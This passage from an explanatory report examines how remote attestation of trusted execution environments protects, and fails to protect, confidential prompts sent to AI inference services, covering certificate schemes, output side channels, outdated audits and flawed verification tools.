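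The method needs cooperation from cloud hosts, which has been patchy. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google Cloud's attestation contained no real endorsement by the operator for Intel's or AMD's protected virtual machines.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared public register that links chips to verified locations. Its members can visit a machine in person, and a majority must approve each addition to the register. The buyer therefore has to trust the members' judgment and that nobody tampers with the machine after the visit.

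*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler method. An organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages. The customer's software performs the usual checks, then looks for that identifier in the organisation's certificate. An attacker who has extracted a key from their own chip fails this test, because the maker's certificate ties the key to that chip, which the organisation never certified. The extra step takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with 300 to 550 milliseconds for TPM evidence. The organisation can also withdraw a machine immediately, without waiting for the chip maker.

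TEE Anchor does not protect against attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, a case that Sakurai excludes, so its value depends on who signs the certificate. The law firm would benefit from a certificate signed by a large cloud host with no interest in legal transcripts, but one signed by a model provider that runs its own data centre would only be the provider's promise in machine-readable form.

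AMD and Intel have related schemes, each of which works only with its maker's chips. AMD lets enrolled cloud hosts use a signing key that shows which host a report came from, and Intel lets the owner of a server sign for it. Meta also publishes the identities of its authorised WhatsApp servers in external logs, so outsiders can at least see which machines it has approved.

### Where the text leaves the protected area

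Remote attestation leaves several gaps even when no one attacks it. A valid attestation covers only the model provider's TEE, but the partner's transcript is readable on the laptop, at the transcription company, on the app vendor's server and in the vendor's database before it gets there.

Providers also define the protected area narrowly. *OpenPcc* excludes load balancers that decrypt traffic and any processing before the model runs. In the meeting assistant, that processing would include searching earlier meetings with the same client. In the WhatsApp review, Trail of Bits found that sensitive data could end up in a log on the user's phone. It rated the problem as low severity, but a similar log on a shared office laptop would concern a law firm more.

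The outputs that a TEE has to release, such as token counts and misuse warnings, can also carry information about the text. NCC Group's (2025) review of WhatsApp's summaries covered logging and metrics inside the protected machines, and a buyer's adviser should check these too. The size and format of each permitted output limit how much it can reveal. For example, a safety signal with 20 possible categories and five severities has 100 combinations, so it can carry at most about 6.6 bits. A 9,000-word transcript of an hour's meeting takes up roughly 100,000 bits even after compression, so leaking all of it would take about 15,000 signals. A single signal can still do harm if the category is "fraud" and the provider knows which law firm sent the request. A free-text error message has no such limit and could contain a whole paragraph of the transcript.

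The cloud host can see when the protected machine is busy and how long each operation takes. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that hardware has reduced but not eliminated what an operator can infer from this timing.

### Checks that go out of date or never happen

A security review covers the version of the software that the reviewers examined. Trail of Bits and NCC Group reported on WhatsApp's service in August 2025. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the company revised its technical description in March and October 2026. The revisions may have improved the service, but a customer who relies on the 2025 reviews has to find out what changed.

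The provider also often supplies the software that does the checking. WhatsApp's app accepts or rejects versions of AMD's firmware based on values that Meta writes into the app. Meta's system originally relied on the version number that the firmware reported instead of the one in AMD's signed certificate, so compromised old firmware could pass as new. Meta corrected this, but the corrected check would still pass on a Milan chip whose root secret someone had extracted.

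*Is private inference real yet?*, an independent public page, automatically tests the attestation of several small AI services every day. In a snapshot from about May 2026, it listed 22 models, and only one passed every check the page required of it. Ten returned incomplete or incorrect evidence, and 11 returned none, in some cases because the model was no longer on offer. A missing report is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, but a customer's software should still refuse to send anything to a service that doesn't provide one.

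The page also described failures that an ordinary customer would have missed. Phala's own models, sold through a service called RedPill, ran on a developer version of the operating system that let the operator log in remotely. The measurement covered this version, so attestation correctly identified the machine even though its operator could log in. The page concluded that no check on the customer's side could fix this. Phala's checking tool also read the signed statements from Intel and Nvidia without verifying their signatures, so it would have accepted statements forged without a stolen key.

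On 5 May 2026, a client program compared model names and found that NEAR AI had answered with a different company's model from the one the user requested. The substitution did not require breaking any hardware, and a customer whose software skipped that comparison would not have known about it.

### What attestation adds to a bare promise

If customers have only the provider's promise, anyone with administrative access to its servers could read the transcript, and so could an intruder who took over their accounts. Attestation stops many of these people from reading it, provided that the customer's software checks the attestation report properly and someone competent has reviewed the attested code.

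| Who might read the transcript | With a bare promise | With attested, reviewed code |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same server who takes over the hypervisor | Yes | No, unless the chip has a flaw |
| The cloud host's administrators, working remotely | Yes | No, unless the chip has a flaw, as Milan does |
| The model provider's engineers | Yes | No, if the code allows no login and keeps no log |
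| Someone who can open the server and controls its operating system | Yes | Yes, on affected hardware |
| The chip maker | Only with help from the operator | Possibly, by vouching for a fake machine |
| The app vendor's staff | Yes | Yes |

Reducing the number of people who can read prompts matters even if none of them is especially dishonest. Suppose that 200 people have this access on an ordinary service and that each has a 0.5% chance of misusing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. If attestation leaves only five people with the necessary access, the chance falls to about 2.5%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that people act independently, though colleagues may influence each other. Still, it shows why a protection that a determined insider can defeat may be worth having.

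Attestation also catches honest mistakes that a promise cannot. If an engineer at the provider turns on a debugging log, managers may sincerely keep telling customers that nothing is stored. In an attested service, the new code produces a new measurement, and the customer's software won't connect until someone approves the change. The attacks on memory and keys require deliberate steps, such as fitting a circuit board to a server or installing five-year-old firmware, so a provider that carried one out would find it much harder to convince a regulator that it had made an error.

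*Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) similarly argues that breaking a TEE takes either a security flaw or active collusion, and that once researchers publish a flaw, customers know to stop trusting the affected machines. This argument does not cover the time before publication. AMD disclosed the first flaw in the Milan attack in 2021, but customers learned only in 2026 that it could expose the root secret. Anyone who worked this out earlier could have forged reports that passed every check, and a customer who kept those reports could not identify them as forgeries today.
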